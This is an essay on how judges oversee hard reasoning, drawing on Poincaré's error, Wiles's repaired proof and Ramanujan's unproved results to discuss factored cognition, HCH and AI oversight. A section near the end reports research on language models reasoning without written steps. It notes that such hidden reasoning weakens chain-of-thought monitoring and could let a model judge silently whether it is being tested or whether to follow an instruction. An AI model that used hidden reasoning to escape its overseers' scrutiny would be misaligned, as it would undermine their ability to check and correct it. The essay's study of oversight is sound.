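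The claim about convergence, which Phragmén had questioned, was also false. Poincaré had assumed that an argument for convergence that worked in some cases also covered this one. The terms of a series can shrink for a long time even if the series doesn't converge. The terms n!/10ⁿ, for example, begin 1, 0.1, 0.02, 0.006 and shrink to about 0.00036, but then they grow, reaching about 265 at n = 30. Poincaré's series likewise gave excellent approximations if he stopped early enough, but they had no sum.

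If the series had converged, the curves really would have joined up, because the series for the two curves agree in every term. The distance between the curves is too small for any term to show it. To demonstrate this in the revised paper, Poincaré used a pendulum weakly linked to an oscillator. The curves can close only if a certain integral is zero, and for one type of link Barrow-Green reports a value that is, up to a constant factor,

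$$\frac{1}{\cosh\left(\pi/\sqrt{8\mu}\right)} \approx 2e^{-\pi/\sqrt{8\mu}}.$$

This is never zero, but as μ shrinks it eventually becomes smaller than any power of μ:

| μ | Value of the expression | μ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 10⁻²⁰ |

A judge who compared the two series term by term would never have found a disagreement. The false conclusion came from assuming that the terms contained all the information about the curves.

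Poincaré therefore had two reasons to believe that the curves joined up, the series and a geometrical argument, and both reasons were wrong. Phragmén questioned the series, and Poincaré then found his mistake in the geometrical argument. The letters that Barrow-Green and Rågstedt describe don't show how he got from the series to the corollary. Yoccoz suggests that he had used the geometrical argument as a shortcut, to avoid calculating every term. If so, losing confidence in the series would have given him good reason to recheck the shortcut. In the new introduction, Poincaré wrote that Phragmén had drawn his attention to "a delicate point" and so enabled him to find the error, which fits this account better than Brent's.

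### One crossing leads to infinitely many

Once Poincaré accepted that the curves could cross, he could prove that a single crossing produces an infinite sequence of crossings. The map takes each curve into itself, so if a point lies on both curves, so does every later point the map sends it to. These crossings crowd together near the fixed point. Poincaré later called the orbits through them homoclinic, and mathematicians call the crossings homoclinic points. On such an orbit, the light body leaves the neighbourhood of the unstable orbit and eventually returns to it.

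All the crossings in that sequence belong to one orbit, but Poincaré also proved that there are infinitely many different orbits of this kind. The curves enclose a small region between two crossings. The map keeps moving this region without changing its area, and a theorem from earlier in the paper implies that infinitely many of the region's later images overlap it. Neither curve can cross itself, so an overlap requires the outgoing edge of one region to cross the incoming edge of another.

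The result is a tangle of curves that fold back and forth through each other, and the closed surface that was supposed to confine the light body does not exist. Poincaré could still prove a much weaker kind of stability. Under certain conditions, the light body returns infinitely often, arbitrarily close to its starting position, but it may do almost anything in between.

Yoccoz uses a simplified model, which the mathematician Steve Smale developed in the twentieth century, to explain why such motion is hard to predict. In this model, a string of zeros and ones represents the future of an orbit, and each step removes the first digit. If the string is read as a binary fraction, removing a digit doubles any small difference between two orbits. A difference of one millionth becomes as large as the whole range after about 20 steps, so a forecast that far ahead is useless unless the starting point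 is known to within less than one millionth.

Poincaré hardly drew attention to any of this. He included no picture of the tangle and did not list it among the main results in his introduction. George Birkhoff and Smale later began to analyse it, and chaos became widely known in other sciences only after the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published an article in 1963.

### What questions about steps could do

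A careful reader could have caught the mistake in the corollary without knowing any astronomy. In the first version, Poincaré drew two ways the ends of the curve might lie. In the revised version, he listed four and ruled out all but the one in which the ends cross. Someone who saw only the page with the two drawings might have asked whether they covered every case, as a grader might when marking an olympiad solution. Poincaré made this harder by defining "quasi-closed" so loosely that Barrow-Green finds its exact meaning unclear.

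But nobody knew to check this page. The judges had asked many questions about particular steps, and most of the 93 pages of notes were answers to them. In February 1889, after Poincaré had won, Weierstrass objected that Poincaré had stated without proof a fundamentally important claim about which kinds of series could solve the problem. The earlier questions improved the paper's explanation but did not expose its main error. Phragmén was more successful partly because he kept asking after Poincaré had answered, though he was at first reluctant to accuse such an eminent author of a mistake.

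Even after the corollary was known to be false, it was unclear how much of the paper had to be discarded. Mittag-Leffler feared that almost every page might contain a false result. In his letter of 1 December, Poincaré could already name several results that he believed would survive, including the existence of periodic orbits. An outsider would have struggled to make that list. The first version often used theorems about series without saying where Poincaré had proved them, so even a patient reader could not easily have traced which results depended on which. In the revised version, he stated these theorems at the beginning and numbered the sections consecutively, which made later steps easier to check.

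Poincaré's narrowest repair would have been to delete the corollary and the claim of stability. The paper would then have been correct and still very valuable, but it would not have included homoclinic points. To find them, Poincaré had to ask what followed if the curves crossed, and see that his theorem about returning regions applied to the area between them. A judge could check each step of the resulting proof separately, but choosing to combine those ideas required knowing the whole paper. Poincaré also had to give up a picture of the curves that, Barrow-Green suggests, he may have had in mind from the start.

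The case is limited evidence that judges who know little about a subject can oversee work in it, because Phragmén was a capable mathematician. In November 1889 he wrote a paper applying some of Poincaré's results to other problems. Poincaré also cooperated. He wanted his theorem to be true, but once he had doubts he checked a passage that nobody had asked about and reported the error within a day or so of understanding it. An author who cared only about keeping the prize could have kept defending the series and never mentioned the corollary.

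## Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, repaired with an abandoned method

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. That summer a referee's questions exposed a gap in it, much as Phragmén's questions had led Poincaré to his error. Poincaré had to give up the theorem he wanted, but Wiles repaired his proof by returning to a method he had dropped in 1991.

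### From Fermat's equation to an inequality

The proof concerns elliptic curves, which come from a certain kind of cubic equation in two unknowns. In 1985 Gerhard Frey suggested that a counterexample to Fermat's claim, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, would produce a very odd elliptic curve, y² = x(x + aⁿ)(x − bⁿ). Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that this curve could not be modular. Wiles could therefore prove Fermat's claim by showing that all "semistable" elliptic curves, a class that includes Frey's, are modular.

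A curve is modular if a single, highly symmetric function (a modular form) encodes how many solutions its equation has modulo each prime, with finitely many exceptions. For example, y² + y = x³ − x² has four solutions modulo 2, four modulo 3 and four modulo 5. Subtracting each count from its prime gives −2, −1 and 1. The same numbers appear as the coefficients of t², t³ and t⁵ in

$$t\prod_{n\ge 1}(1-t^n)^2(1-t^{11n})^2 = t-2t^2-t^3+2t^4+t^5+\cdots,$$

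and the match continues for every prime.

Nobody can check infinitely many curves this way, so Wiles compared two collections of algebraic data. Each curve determines data modulo 3, modulo 9, modulo 27 and so on. A theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell shows that, in most cases, the data modulo 3 come from a modular form. Wiles had to show that every suitable extension of these data to higher powers of 3 also comes from a modular form. A ring R describes all the suitable extensions, and a second ring T, called a Hecke ring, describes the modular ones. Every modular extension is suitable, so the only question was whether R describes any extensions that T does not.

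Rubin and Silverberg, in *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, explain how Wiles reduced this question to an inequality. R and T are the same if

$$\#(\text{Selmer group}) \le \#(\mathcal{O}/\eta).$$

The Selmer group is a finite group that measures how much a known modular extension can vary. The number on the right comes from congruences between modular forms. Wiles needed an exact upper bound on the size of the Selmer group.

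In August 1991 Wiles learned that Matthias Flach had taken a first step towards such a bound, using ideas of Victor Kolyvagin. Kolyvagin's method needs an Euler system, which is a family of algebraic objects for many sets of primes. The objects must fit together in a prescribed way. Flach had built them only for sets with one prime, and these limit the group's exponent but not its size. For example, if the exponent is 3, adding three copies of any element gives zero, but the group could have 3, 9, 27 or more elements. Wiles set out to build the rest of the family, and by autumn 1992 he believed he had done so.

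### How the gap passed and how Katz found it

In January 1993 Wiles told his Princeton colleague Nick Katz about the proof. To let Katz check it without attracting attention, Wiles presented the Euler system argument as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". In the 1997 NOVA television documentary *The Proof*, Katz recalls that the students did not know what the calculations were for and stopped coming within weeks, leaving him alone in the audience. The course unintentionally tested whether people could follow the steps without knowing their purpose, though nobody had asked the students to look for errors.

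Katz did know the purpose and was an expert in this kind of mathematics, but he still missed the problem. This was probably because a lecture moves at the speaker's pace, so a listener who finds a claim plausible has to accept it and go on to the next. The mathematicians at the Cambridge conference in June had even less chance of finding the gap, because Wiles sketched the whole theory in three talks and had not made a manuscript public.

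According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the journal's editor divided the 200-page manuscript among six reviewers. Katz and Luc Illusie spent two months reading one section line by line. Katz emailed Wiles a question almost every day, and Wiles could usually answer it. Late in the summer, one answer did not satisfy Katz, and neither did a second. By the end of September, Wiles accepted that the proof had a real problem.

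The gap was in the construction of the Euler system. Wiles had not built all the objects that Kolyvagin's method required, so the bound on the Selmer group did not follow. In December he announced that the calculation of this bound was "not yet complete as it stands".

Other mathematicians could quickly tell which results were affected, because Rubin and Silverberg's report soon listed those that relied on the Euler system and those that didn't. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on it. Another theorem did not, and it still gave infinitely many essentially different modular curves, which nobody had been able to do before. Mittag-Leffler had no such list for Poincaré's memoir in 1889.

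The finished argument could therefore be checked in parts, and the check worked. But the checkers were experts, and the check needed an expert to recognise that Wiles's replies had not settled the question.

### The repair

Through the autumn Wiles tried small changes to the construction. Peter Sarnak, another Princeton colleague, compares this to fitting a carpet too big for the room, because each repair caused a problem elsewhere. Wiles's former student Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994. When local repairs failed, they tried a new argument based on the prime 2, which reached an impasse at the end of August. Taylor still thought the Euler system might be saved, so Wiles took one last look at it, partly to state exactly what was blocking it. On 19 September he saw how to complete the approach he had dropped three years earlier.

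That approach borrowed from Iwasawa theory, which studies an infinite tower of number systems, each containing the one before. In good cases the rings attached to the tower have a limit that is a power series ring, which is easy to work with. Wiles could not make the tower work for his problem, so he kept the number system fixed and brought in extra "auxiliary" primes. This gave the right bound on the Selmer group, but only if T was a complete intersection, meaning that it can be described with as many equations as variables. He could not prove that, and without a tower he had no obvious way to take a limit.

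Taylor and Wiles found another way to take a limit. Let p be the prime whose powers the argument uses, such as 3. At each stage n, they choose the same number of auxiliary primes, all of which leave remainder 1 when divided by pⁿ. For p = 3, the smallest primes with the right remainders at the first three stages are 7, 19 and 109, though the argument also imposes other conditions. Each auxiliary prime enlarges the ring and gives it a group of symmetries of size at least pⁿ, so the ring looks more like a power series ring as n grows.

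The rings at different stages use different primes and have no natural maps between them. But there are only finitely many possibilities for these rings up to any given precision, so infinitely many stages agree to that precision. Taylor and Wiles pick out stages that agree to higher and higher precision and glue them into a power series ring. Imposing one equation for each auxiliary prime then gives back T with as many equations as variables, which is the property Wiles had been missing.

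In the introduction to the published proof, Wiles (1995), in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, explains where the missing pieces came from:

| What the 1991 approach lacked | When Wiles got it |
|---|---|
| The special primes, with remainder 1 | Autumn 1992, while extending Flach's work |
| A theorem about rings at those primes | June 1993, from Ehud de Shalit at the Cambridge conference |
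| The use of those primes in the old argument | 1994, "almost unconsciously", while presenting part of it in a Princeton lecture |
| A way to glue the rings together | 19 September 1994 |

Before 1992 Wiles had used only auxiliary primes with remainder −1, for which his geometric techniques worked. He noticed the better primes because of his failed Euler system attempt. The new argument was also shorter. In October, Rubin (1994) told mathematicians in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem* that removing the Euler system had made the proof significantly simpler, and that Gerd Faltings had apparently simplified it further.

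### Judging the search in 1991

If a judge had reviewed the auxiliary-prime approach one step at a time in August 1991, most steps would have passed. A labeller using OpenAI's categories might have marked the early steps "positive" and many later ones "neutral", meaning correct but making no progress. A judge estimating the chance of success would probably have lowered that estimate, since Wiles had searched for a limiting process without finding one.

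Wiles knew more about the problem than any such judge, and he put the approach aside completely. This was reasonable at the time, because Flach's paper dealt with exactly the formula he needed. A judge could not have seen the old approach's value without the later discoveries in the table, and checking the existing steps more carefully would not have produced those discoveries.

The decision to switch is also hard to judge in hindsight. Under the rule that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, adopting Flach's method was a major mistake, because Wiles had to undo it. But if a judge had stopped him from adopting it in 1991, he might not have noticed the special primes. Wiles's detour lasted three years, whereas language models usually backtrack within a single solution.

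A simpler kind of oversight might have helped. Someone could have written down that the old approach needed a substitute for the power series ring, then compared each new result with that note. Keeping the list would have been easy. Spotting the match would have been much harder, since it required understanding both the old obstacle and de Shalit's theorem. Wiles understood both and still took 15 months to connect them. In February 1994 the number theorist Henri Darmon encouraged him to reconsider part of the old argument, advice to which, Wiles writes, he "paid no heed" at the time. (Nearly all of this comes from Wiles's own recollections. He worked in secret, so few other people could have recorded what looked promising in 1991.)

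It would also have been hard to tell whether the Euler system approach was a dead end. *Iwasawa theory for the symmetric square of a modular form* (Loeffler and Zerbes, 2015) describes Flach's work as a "fragment" of an Euler system that nobody had managed to complete by Flach's methods. *An Euler system for the adjoint of a modular form* (Loeffler and Zerbes, 2023) constructs one by a different method. It bounds a closely related Selmer group, but only up to powers of p, and Wiles needed an exact bound.

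In *On the adjoint Selmer groups of semi-stable elliptic curves*, Kim (2024) returned to Flach's objects and built a related structure that gives the exact bound up to an unknown constant. Showing that p does not divide this constant is equivalent to proving a central case of Wiles's theorem, so Kim does not yet have a new proof. Kim also reports that another Euler system, by Marco Sangiovanni and Chris Skinner, does imply that R and T are the same under an extra condition. Mathematicians are still working out how far the approach can go, thirty years after Katz took one summer to show that a step was incomplete.

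### The formal proof of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The run took 11 days in August and produced about 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses some 29,500 intermediate theorems, averaging about 440 lines each. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. Checking the statement is unusually easy here because the theorem involves only whole numbers, powers and equality, but a careless version that allows zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

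Claude formalised the repaired argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the proof follows Wiles and Taylor as set out by Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and proves the deep results it relies on in the special cases it needs. The formalisation therefore confirms that the 1994 repair works, but does not show whether anyone could have completed the Euler system. If Wiles had tried to write the 1993 version in Lean, he would have had to leave the missing construction as an explicit gap, and Katz would not have needed to find it.

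Few mathematicians had doubted the repaired proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a community project to formalise the theorem since 2024, had put the chance that the proof was correct at 99.9%. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes him as saying that the formal version follows the early literature and "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He was far more impressed that AI could formalise so much of it.

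The run is also evidence about dividing up work. In Claude's first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped create. DAPLab (2026) describes the structure it is built around as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each agent could take one statement, and the tree showed what depended on it. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

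Some of the planning still required knowledge of the whole proof. On the fourth day, an agent looked at a lemma that another agent had expected to take a few days. It found that the lemma as stated needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. All the agents also had a published proof to follow. The run shows that agents can divide up the work of formalising a known argument, but unlike Wiles, they did not have to find the argument.

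In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, Buzzard recalls downloading the code and quickly running out of memory when he tried to compile it. Whether the code compiles is one of four questions he asks about any AI-written Lean proof, and he told Anthropic that he could not vouch for this one until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

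## Ramanujan, who gave results without steps

Katz could find the gap in Wiles's proof because Wiles had written it down. In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a 25-year-old accounts clerk at the port of Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy more than 120 results with almost no proofs. Ramanujan had failed his college examinations and learned much of his mathematics from a book that tersely listed thousands of results.

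### The letters to Hardy

Hardy showed the letter to his collaborator John Littlewood. They knew some of the results, but many were new. Wolfram's *Who Was Ramanujan?* quotes Hardy's later explanation that the new ones "must be true", since nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Hardy was judging the author, because the letter gave no steps to judge. He wrote back to ask for proofs, and sorted the results by how new and important they seemed. At first he put only the claims about counting primes in the top group, and those turned out to be wrong.

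Ramanujan would not explain his methods by letter because he expected Hardy to react like a professor in London, who had warned him about infinite series that have no ordinary sum. His example was 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12. This is false as ordinary addition. But the Riemann zeta function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever s is greater than 1, and mathematicians can extend it to other values of s. At s = −1, where the terms would be 1, 2, 3 and so on, its value is −1/12. A labeller who saw only Ramanujan's line would have marked it wrong, although it expressed a true result in an unusual way.

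Littlewood suspected that Ramanujan left out the steps behind his results because he feared theft. Ramanujan replied that the idea pained him and that he would gladly share what he had. Hardy, who had worked with him for years, gave a different explanation in an obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* (Hardy, 1921). He wrote that Ramanujan reached his results by mixing argument, intuition and generalisation from examples, and was "entirely unable to give any coherent account" of how he did it. Questioning an author about missing steps does little good if the author is honest but can't answer.

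The notebooks Ramanujan filled in India contain some 3,500 theorems, few with proofs. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who worked through all of them to supply the proofs, believes that Ramanujan did work out every step. Paper was expensive, so he did much of his work on a slate and copied down the results. If Berndt is right, the steps existed and Ramanujan erased them. Someone checking the notebooks later still couldn't see the steps, but the notebooks would be poor evidence that such reasoning has none.

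### The house-number puzzle

In the best-known story about Ramanujan's intuition, his friend P. C. Mahalanobis read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), a post on an AI alignment forum, quotes the usual account, in which Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. (A continued fraction has another fraction in its denominator, which has another in its own, and so on.) He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had asked himself which one.

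The answer is easy to reconstruct with school algebra. The numbers before x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and all the numbers on the street add up to n(n + 1)/2. The two sides balance when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Writing a for 2n + 1 and b for 2x turns this into

$$a^2 - 2b^2 = 1.$$

For large numbers, a/b must therefore be very close to √2, and √2 has the continued fraction

$$\sqrt2 = 1+\cfrac{1}{2+\cfrac{1}{2+\cfrac{1}{2+\cdots}}}.$$

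Cutting the continued fraction off after each level in turn gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 17/12 gives a street of n = 8 houses with x = 6, 99/70 gives n = 49 and x = 35, and 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the required range.

Anyone can verify that answer without knowing about continued fractions, because the numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288. Finding it doesn't take insight either. In a version of factored cognition, 451 helpers could each test one value of n. One of them would find the answer, but none would learn that a single rule generates every solution.

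The rule needs a proof, which a judge can also check in steps. If a and b solve the equation, then so do 3a + 4b and 2a + 3b, because

$$(3a+4b)^2 - 2(2a+3b)^2 = a^2 - 2b^2.$$

Starting from 3 and 2, this produces 17 and 12, then 99 and 70, and so on. Running it backwards reduces any solution step by step to a = 1 and b = 0, so the list is complete. The proof shows that the continued fraction works, but not that Ramanujan thought of it this way.

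Ramanujan may have recognised the type of problem. The equation a² − 2b² = 1 is a Pell equation, and continued fractions are a standard way to solve one. Hardy ranked Ramanujan's formal mastery of continued fractions above that of any other mathematician. An expert could plausibly get from the puzzle to the words "continued fraction" within a minute.

Another of Ramanujan's famous flashes of insight has a similar explanation. Hardy once visited him in hospital and mentioned that his taxi had the dull number 1729. Ramanujan answered that it was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). According to Berndt, he had written this in a notebook before he came to England. When Hardy then asked about fourth powers, Ramanujan had no answer ready. He thought for a moment, could see no obvious example, and guessed correctly that the first one must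 be very large (it is 635,318,657).

### Two patterns that survive the first checks

Hardy reports that Ramanujan worked from numerical examples far more than most modern mathematicians did. He found all his divisibility rules for partitions this way. A partition is a way of writing a number as a sum, as in the relay puzzle about 100, except that the number on its own also counts. There are 5 partitions of 4, 30 of 9, 135 of 14 and 490 of 19, all multiples of 5. The pattern continues with every fifth number after that. With p(n) for the number of partitions of n, Ramanujan found a formula that explains why:

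$$p(4)+p(9)x+p(14)x^2+\cdots = 5\,\frac{\{(1-x^5)(1-x^{10})(1-x^{15})\cdots\}^5}{\{(1-x)(1-x^2)(1-x^3)\cdots\}^6}.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 5 times a series of whole numbers, so every count on the left is a multiple of 5. Hardy said that if he had to choose one formula from all of Ramanujan's work, it would be this one.

The first letter contained another claim that holds up well in examples. Let c(n) be the coefficient of xⁿ in

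$$\frac{1}{1-2x+2x^4-2x^9+2x^{16}-\cdots}.$$

These coefficients are easy to calculate one after another, since c(0) = 1 and c(n) = 2[c(n − 1) − c(n − 4) + c(n − 9) − …], stopping when the number in brackets would be negative. Ramanujan stated that c(n) is the nearest whole number to

$$\frac{1}{4n}\left(\cosh \pi\sqrt n - \frac{\sinh \pi\sqrt n}{\pi\sqrt n}\right).$$

| n | Ramanujan's expression | True coefficient |
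|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 5 | 24.10 | 24 |
| 10 | 231.94 | 232 |
| 18 | 3,947.53 | 3,948 |
| 19 | 5,400.11 | 5,400 |
| 20 | 7,336.52 | 7,336 |

The claim is correct for the first 19 coefficients and fails at the twentieth, where the expression rounds up to 7,337. Someone who tested 19 cases of each pattern would have had equally good reason to believe both. A checker who discarded every false result would have discarded this claim, which Hardy called "quite untrue" but extremely interesting and later credited with leading to his joint work with Ramanujan on partitions.

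The false claims about primes were more serious, because Ramanujan cared most about them. He wrote that he had a formula for the number of primes below any given number, with a negligible error. Formulas of this type are very accurate. One gives 78,527 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. But the error swings between too high and too low, and the swings grow without limit.

The errors in Ramanujan's formula for counting primes come from the zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many complex numbers (numbers with an imaginary part). Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes. Hardy wrote that Ramanujan's theory of primes was what the theory might be if there were no such zeros. Ramanujan had only the vaguest idea of what a function of a complex variable was, so he had no way to look for the zeros. Testing the formula on small numbers would have made him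 more confident, and a helper who knew only what he knew would have made the same mistake.

Hardy decided against teaching Ramanujan modern mathematics from the beginning, partly because he was afraid of destroying his confidence. Instead, he taught him the essentials and completely rewrote his early manuscripts for publication. According to Hardy, within a few years Ramanujan "knew when he had proved a theorem and when he had not", and his ideas came as freely as before. In this one case, learning to prove results did not visibly harm the ability to find them.

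### Whether a tree of people could know as much

The 2019 post is about whether HCH, an imaginary tree of people who delegate questions to copies of the tree, could match an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. It uses two of Christiano's terms. One system epistemically dominates another if it knows everything useful that the other knows, so someone who had heard both would never have a reason to prefer the other's opinion. A system is ascription universal if it epistemically dominates every computation up to some size, whatever beliefs an observer might reasonably ascribe to that computation. An AI system that knew about a flaw in its own work could not fool an overseer with this property, because the overseer would know about the flaw too.

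The case for HCH starts from the fact that a theorem-prover is a program, so people in the tree could carry out its calculations by hand, each multiplying two numbers and passing on the result. The tree would then produce the same theorems. But nobody in it would know why the program preferred one formula to another, just as none of the 451 helpers would know about √2. To dominate the program, the tree would also have to study it, work out which patterns it had learned, and test whether they were reliable.

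Hardy gives some reason to think this possible. He doubted that Ramanujan thought in a fundamentally different way from other mathematicians, though he said he could not be confident. The house puzzle fits that view, because other people can reconstruct the steps to the answer.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that explicit verbal reasoning is good enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as its author knew, no mathematician since has worked in his style. The post treats reproducing the intuitions as necessary for universality, but allows that this may be a misunderstanding. It may well be, because the HCH tree only has to know what Ramanujan knew and can get there by another route. That is easier for an explicit claim, such as a formula, than for an unspoken sense of which formulas are worth trying. Ramanujan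 never wrote that sense down as a list of claims, so it can't be verified one claim at a time.

One reader of the post objected that understanding a program can take far more effort than running it. Christiano had assumed that a tree with a budget of kN could dominate any computation that it could simulate with a budget of N, where k is a fairly small number. If N is a million steps and k is 100, the tree may use 100 million steps. But if understanding the program takes N² steps, the tree needs a trillion, and the shortfall grows as programs get larger. The reader's example was a prover that guides its search by estimating how likely unproved statements are to be true. Understanding it might first require a new theory of what such estimates mean.

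The same reader suggested a weaker rule of treating any computation as suspect if the tree can't understand it within its budget. This seems safer and is roughly what Hardy did when he asked for proofs. But it also means doing without the unexplained results until somebody finds another way to justify them, which took most of a century for some of Ramanujan's.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said on a podcast that factored cognition has trouble with people like Ramanujan, who hear a difficult problem and simply have the answer, which "does not sound very decomposable". Rafael Harth's *Intuition* replies that intuition isn't a separate way of thinking. People catch a ball or know that 8 × 5 is 40 without being aware of how they do it, but they don't usually call either one intuition. They use the word when they can't explain a result afterwards. Someone may feel that a conjecture is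 true, but if they find a proof two minutes later, they cite the proof from then on instead of their intuition.

Harth calls the operations that a mind performs without showing its work "primitives", a term he takes from another researcher. Different people have different primitives. A programmer may know that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while someone else gets there by doubling 512. The second person needs several steps where the programmer needs one, so an expert's single step can sometimes be broken into steps that a beginner can follow, as in the house puzzle.

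This makes intuition less mysterious, but Harth doesn't think it rescues factored cognition. People acquire primitives mostly through long experience, and nobody can hand one over by describing it. If mastery takes 10,000 hours, that is 40,000 turns of 15 minutes in Ought's thought experiment. A tree could easily supply so many turns, but each would go to a fresh copy, so no copy would build up the experience. Starting with an expert helps, though the tree can't add much to what the expert already has. (The same limit doesn't apply to iterated amplification, in which the model's own training can supply the experience. The overseer then has to trust primitives that belong to the model.)

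### Models that reason without writing

Language models also give answers without written steps, and they are getting better at it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models that had to answer without writing any reasoning first. GPT-5.5, the best of them, got about half the questions right when the questions took people roughly three minutes. This time had doubled about once a year since 2019. Some of the questions tested recall, so the models may have remembered some answers, as Ramanujan did with 1729.

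A larger jump came later in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, earlier models had solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take an estimated 40 minutes. The institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

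Models seem to get better at reasoning without writing out the steps as they improve in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to lower perplexity after initial training, which means the model predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture also increase the ability. Developers want better prediction anyway, so they are likely to get more unwritten reasoning whether or not they want it.

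Forty minutes is short compared with research, and a model that works for days still has to write a good deal down. But each written step can now leave out more of the work. If a model writes "the answer is a continued fraction" and then proves the rule, a judge can check the proof and still not learn why the model tried continued fractions. Researchers can rerun a model and examine the numbers inside it, which Hardy could not do with Ramanujan. The objection about effort then applies, because understanding those numbers may take much more work than producing them.

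The missing steps matter fairly little for a theorem. Berndt could prove the results in the notebooks without knowing how Ramanujan had found them, and a proof assistant can check a model's theorem in the same way. But other things that a model works out silently can't be checked with a proof. Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of unwritten reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. An overseer can't look for mistakes in steps that the model never wrote.

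## The 2026 two-thirds theorem on zeta zeros, found by a coordinator and sixty agents

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a theorem that one of its models had found, and published an unusually detailed record of the search. The theorem is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which cause the errors in Ramanujan's formula for counting primes. Apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even integers, every zero is a complex number with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that this real part is always 1/2, which would put these zeros on one vertical line, called the critical line.

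Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. An unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 has since superseded this bound, but the search is still useful evidence about factored cognition, because one instance of Claude divided the work among sixty others that could see very little of the whole.

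### An account written by the model

The fullest source on the search is Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*. Claude wrote it from the logs of its own runs, and no person wrote or edited the text. Nobody has independently verified its intermediate mathematics, though mathematicians checked the published theorem. The account corrects two places where the coordinating instance credited the wrong agent, so it is not simply flattering.

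Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* lets readers check part of this account. It reproduces one agent's brief, messages and notes word for word, with timestamps, and summarises most of its commands. But the exported logs did not include the model's private reasoning, so readers can see that the agent did nothing visible for 32 minutes and wrote out a theorem soon afterwards, but not how it arrived at the theorem.

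### One coordinator and sixty briefs

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner then asked it to try again, in a conversation that lasted 54 hours. The instance of Claude in that conversation acted as coordinator and did almost no mathematics. It launched other instances as agents and gave each a written brief with a target, a list of files to read and usually a predicted result. An agent could see its brief and those files, but not the conversation or the other agents. When an agent finished, the coordinator usually read only its final message.

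The arrangement of coordinator and agents resembles Ought's tree of helpers, but the pieces of work were much larger. Players in Ought's relay had ten minutes each, whereas the agent that found the first important result worked for three and a half hours from a brief of about 6,000 characters. The coordinator also followed the project from beginning to end, which nobody in a relay could do.

Claude later sorted the sixty launches by what they had turned out to be for:

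| Purpose | Agents |
|---|---|
| Finding the two main ideas | 2 |
| Attempts on the hypothesis that were refuted, closed or unused | 30 |
| Work that helped the paper but not its proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Refereeing and other checks | 13 |
| Reviewing the literature and writing the paper | 2 |

The thirty unsuccessful attempts included models borrowed from physics and new ways to estimate sums over primes. Most ended in a proof that the idea could not work, or in a statement at least as hard to prove as the hypothesis. When Sumner took this as progress, the coordinator replied that the agents had only rediscovered what experts already believed.

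Nearly every research brief asked for a test on a control case, such as a function that resembles the zeta function but has zeros off the critical line. If an argument would also "prove" the hypothesis for that function, it must contain a mistake. An argument that passes the test may still be wrong, but a judge can reject one that fails without finding the bad step, which makes the test useful for long arguments that are hard to read.

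### A failure with a use

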